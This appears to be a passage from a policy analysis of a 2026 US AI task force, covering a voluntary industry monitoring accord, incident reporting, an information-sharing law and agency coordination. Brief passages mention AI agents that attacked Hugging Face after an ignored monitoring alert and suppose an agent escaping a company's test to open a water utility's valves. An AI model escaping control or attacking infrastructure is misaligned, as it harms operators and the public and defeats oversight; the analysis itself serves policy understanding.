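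Under the charter, the group will examine AI's risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Its report to Trump is due within 120 days, or by about 12 February 2027 if the period starts on the charter's date. The report will also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation could do.

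### Who handles what

| Task | Who is working on it | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports from AI developers | Michael, who described progress on national standards in November | Nothing yet |
| Reports of attacks on banks, utilities and emergency services | The task force, which is discussing options | Nothing yet |
| Crimes and lawsuits involving AI | The Justice Department's own task force | Prosecutions and civil cases |
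| Unfair or deceptive business practices | The FTC | Documents and testimony |
| The voluntary accord | The six companies, their auditors and their boards | Nothing |

Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the one-page accord at the White House on the same day as Trump's order. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of protection. Companies will monitor their models during training and use, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works and fix problems. Outside auditors will test the monitoring and the internal checks, and an independent committee of the board will read the audits and enforce repairs. The law firm says the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. According to El Cronista, nothing the White House had released when Trump announced the task force gave it a role in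 enforcing the accord.

OpenAI had part of the first layer in place before the Hugging Face attack, but staff did not stop the test when a monitoring tool raised an alert. An auditor or a board committee might have challenged that decision, but probably not in the two weeks before the attack. None of the four layers requires a company to tell the government or the victim about a breach.

The FTC can be more forceful. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October the agency issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent AI security incidents. Ferguson helps run a task force that wants companies to volunteer information about incidents, while his agency is demanding such information from two of them for an investigation. The task force is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. A cautious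 company lawyer might therefore advise sharing as little as possible with the task force.

### The November meeting

Members of the task force met on 12 November to discuss how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks, CNA reported. Michael talked about progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The members also discussed how banks, energy companies and other infrastructure operators could disclose weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. An administration spokesperson gave this account of the meeting. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) describes both the standards and the protected disclosures as ideas under discussion, and neither it nor the CNA report mentions a decision.

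Victims often cannot tell whether AI was involved in an attack, which complicates a reporting scheme for "AI-powered" attacks. If an intruder logged in to a water utility's network overnight with a stolen password and opened several valves in quick succession, the utility might not know whether the intruder was a person running a simple program, a criminal's AI agent, or an agent that had escaped from a company's test. Even Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI got in touch. The utility could report quickly only if the scheme accepted reports from operators who did not yet know the cause.

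According to CNA, the discussion was also about attacks. Like the 2022 federal reporting law, a scheme limited to attacks might miss a failure of a utility's own learned controller.

### The information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already shields companies from liability when they share details of digital threats with one another and the government. It also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

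The cyber information-sharing law was originally due to expire on 30 September 2025. It has lapsed twice since then, according to a post on a small blog, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a temporary funding bill in September 2026 moved the expiry date to 11 December.

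Thirty-five business associations, including groups that represent banks, energy companies and water utilities, want a longer renewal. On 1 November, they asked Congress to keep a section of the House's annual defence bill that would extend the law through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the section would also define AI in the law and require the government to maintain the ability to share threat information in real time. However, the law is about cyber threats, so it might not protect a utility that reported a fault in its own controller.

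The Senate is holding up renewal of the 2015 cyber information-sharing law. Rand Paul, who chairs its homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The Senate's own defence bill stalled in July, when a vote to begin considering it failed for reasons unrelated to the 2015 law. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the bill's overall cost.

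In early December the defence bill was still under negotiation. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill so that both would pass. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that the White House had also sent Congress its requests for another temporary funding bill. The 2015 law could therefore get one more short extension, which would keep the protections in force, but companies would have to plan for another possible lapse within months.

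### The missing cybersecurity agency

Geller (2026) found in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussion of the new group had left out CISA. Experts warned that without the agency, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

This is a change from June, when Trump signed an earlier order on AI and cybersecurity. That order (Federal Register, 2026) makes CISA, the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA) jointly responsible for a section on the secure deployment of advanced models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists each of the order's tasks with a lead agency and a due date. The White House has published no similar list for Clayton's group.

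CISA may still take part through its parent department, Homeland Security, which Hindustan Times names among the agencies the group will work with. But operators would benefit from CISA's direct involvement, because it already advises them on AI in industrial plants and is responsible for the pending 72-hour reporting rule. If Clayton's group designs a reporting scheme without CISA, a utility could have to file two federal reports in different formats about the same attack while it needs its staff to run pumps by hand.

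The Energy Department is missing from Hindustan Times' list too, though the list is incomplete. The group would need the department's emergency powers in any crisis that threatened the power supply.

### Where technical staff would come from

The people named to the task force so far are senior officials and policy advisers. If an AI system failed at a power company, the task force would also need people who could trace the system's actions through logs, test copies of the model and understand the company's equipment, and few people can do all three.

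Kupor's agency could recruit some of them. In June Trump gave it 60 days to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the United States Tech Force programme. New recruits may be good at tracing an intruder, but they would not know a particular plant or have trained a large AI model. The group could borrow specialists from the NSA and CISA, but this would take them away from other work during a national emergency.

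The people who know the models best work at AI companies. The investigators of the 2003 blackout relied on volunteers from the industry, and this worked fairly well, but it would be more awkward for the AI task force. An OpenAI engineer who helped the task force understand an incident might be helping to build a case against OpenAI, since the FTC could demand the same records. The government could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which experts it would call on and what they could tell regulators, but it has announced no such agreement.

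### The Justice Department's parallel task force

Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force inside the Justice Department on 13 October, two days before the White House group received its charter, and the department announced it on 5 November. The task force organises criminal and civil cases involving AI, and its members include the FBI and the department's national security, antitrust and fraud divisions. It is also the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

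One of the task force's jobs is to stop investigators from interfering with one another's work. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they open an AI-related investigation and again before they file charges or settle a case. They can skip these notices in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to the public or a risk of losing evidence.

This should help if, for example, federal prosecutors in two cities both want to charge the owner of an AI agent that broke into a power company. It would help less in disputes with agencies outside the department. The FBI might want the company to keep a compromised server running so that investigators could watch the intruder, while CISA advised disconnecting the server and the FTC demanded records from the AI's developer. The Justice task force can pass messages between these agencies, but it cannot settle their disagreements. Clayton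 could try to settle them, but if he failed, he would have to take the matter to Wiles or Trump.

The department's new task force also took over the staff and open matters of the AI Litigation Task Force, which Pam Bondi, then attorney general, had announced in January 2026. Trump had called for that earlier task force in a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. The Justice Department could therefore challenge California's and New York's reporting requirements in court while Clayton's group considers whether the federal government should adopt its own.

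### Earlier attempts at coordination

Under President Joe Biden, federal agencies had begun to organise for AI incidents. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, set up an interagency task force to test AI models for national security risks. It drew on the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, among others, so it had access to technical staff, which Clayton's group has yet to find.

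CISA ran two exercises in 2024 in which officials and companies practised responding to an AI security incident. It used the lessons to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies could voluntarily share information about such incidents. Less than a week later, Trump took office and revoked Biden's main order on AI. His own order, in the Federal Register (2025), started a review of what agencies had done under the old one. The AI Safety Institute remained, but by June 2025 it had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

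Clayton's group is now working on some of the same questions, such as what companies should report and how to protect them when they do. It could save time by starting with CISA's playbook, which is another reason to involve the agency.

### The case for a voluntary approach

When the White House presented the accord, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The White House's June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits Trump with eliminating "overreaching and harmful" Biden policies and presents AI as a field that the United States, whose main rival is China, must continue to dominate.

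The administration can fairly say that a voluntary approach is quick. Six companies signed the accord at the end of a single meeting, while Congress has failed for more than a year to pass a long-term renewal of an information-sharing law that the affected industries want. Ferguson has also warned that AI companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

Competition is a stronger argument against rules that delay new models than against incident reporting. Companies report incidents after they happen, and can do so confidentially. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a duty to report incidents, so they apparently don't expect it to slow them down much.

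Clayton expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, as they did in finance, where the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out risk models with the industry. But those regulators could inspect and penalise the firms, so firms had good reason to answer the SEC's questions after the flash crash. Clayton's group has no comparable power over AI companies.

### The critics and the new Congress

Democrats have focused on this lack of authority. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the task force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, according to Hindustan Times. Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations exercise. Some AI executives have also asked for federal regulation, but Trump has ruled it out.

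The critics will soon have more power because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the new version would expand incident reporting and override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, and Trump could veto the bill.

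The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to go further. Its proposals include mandatory incident reporting, liability rules for AI and a government power to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Clayton's group is already studying the first two. Press accounts of its charter do not mention a power to halt models, which would matter most of the three if the owner of a dangerous system refused to stop it.

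Congress also has coordination problems. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. Members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. It would use members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services to find out what happened. Because a caucus cannot issue subpoenas, it would depend on voluntary cooperation.

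Even committees that can issue subpoenas may face delays. Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work and to coordinate their answers with the White House, according to Defense Daily. The directive could cover AI companies with federal contracts. Clayton's report is due about six weeks after the new Congress meets in January, and lawmakers who want to question its findings may have to get some of their evidence through the White House.
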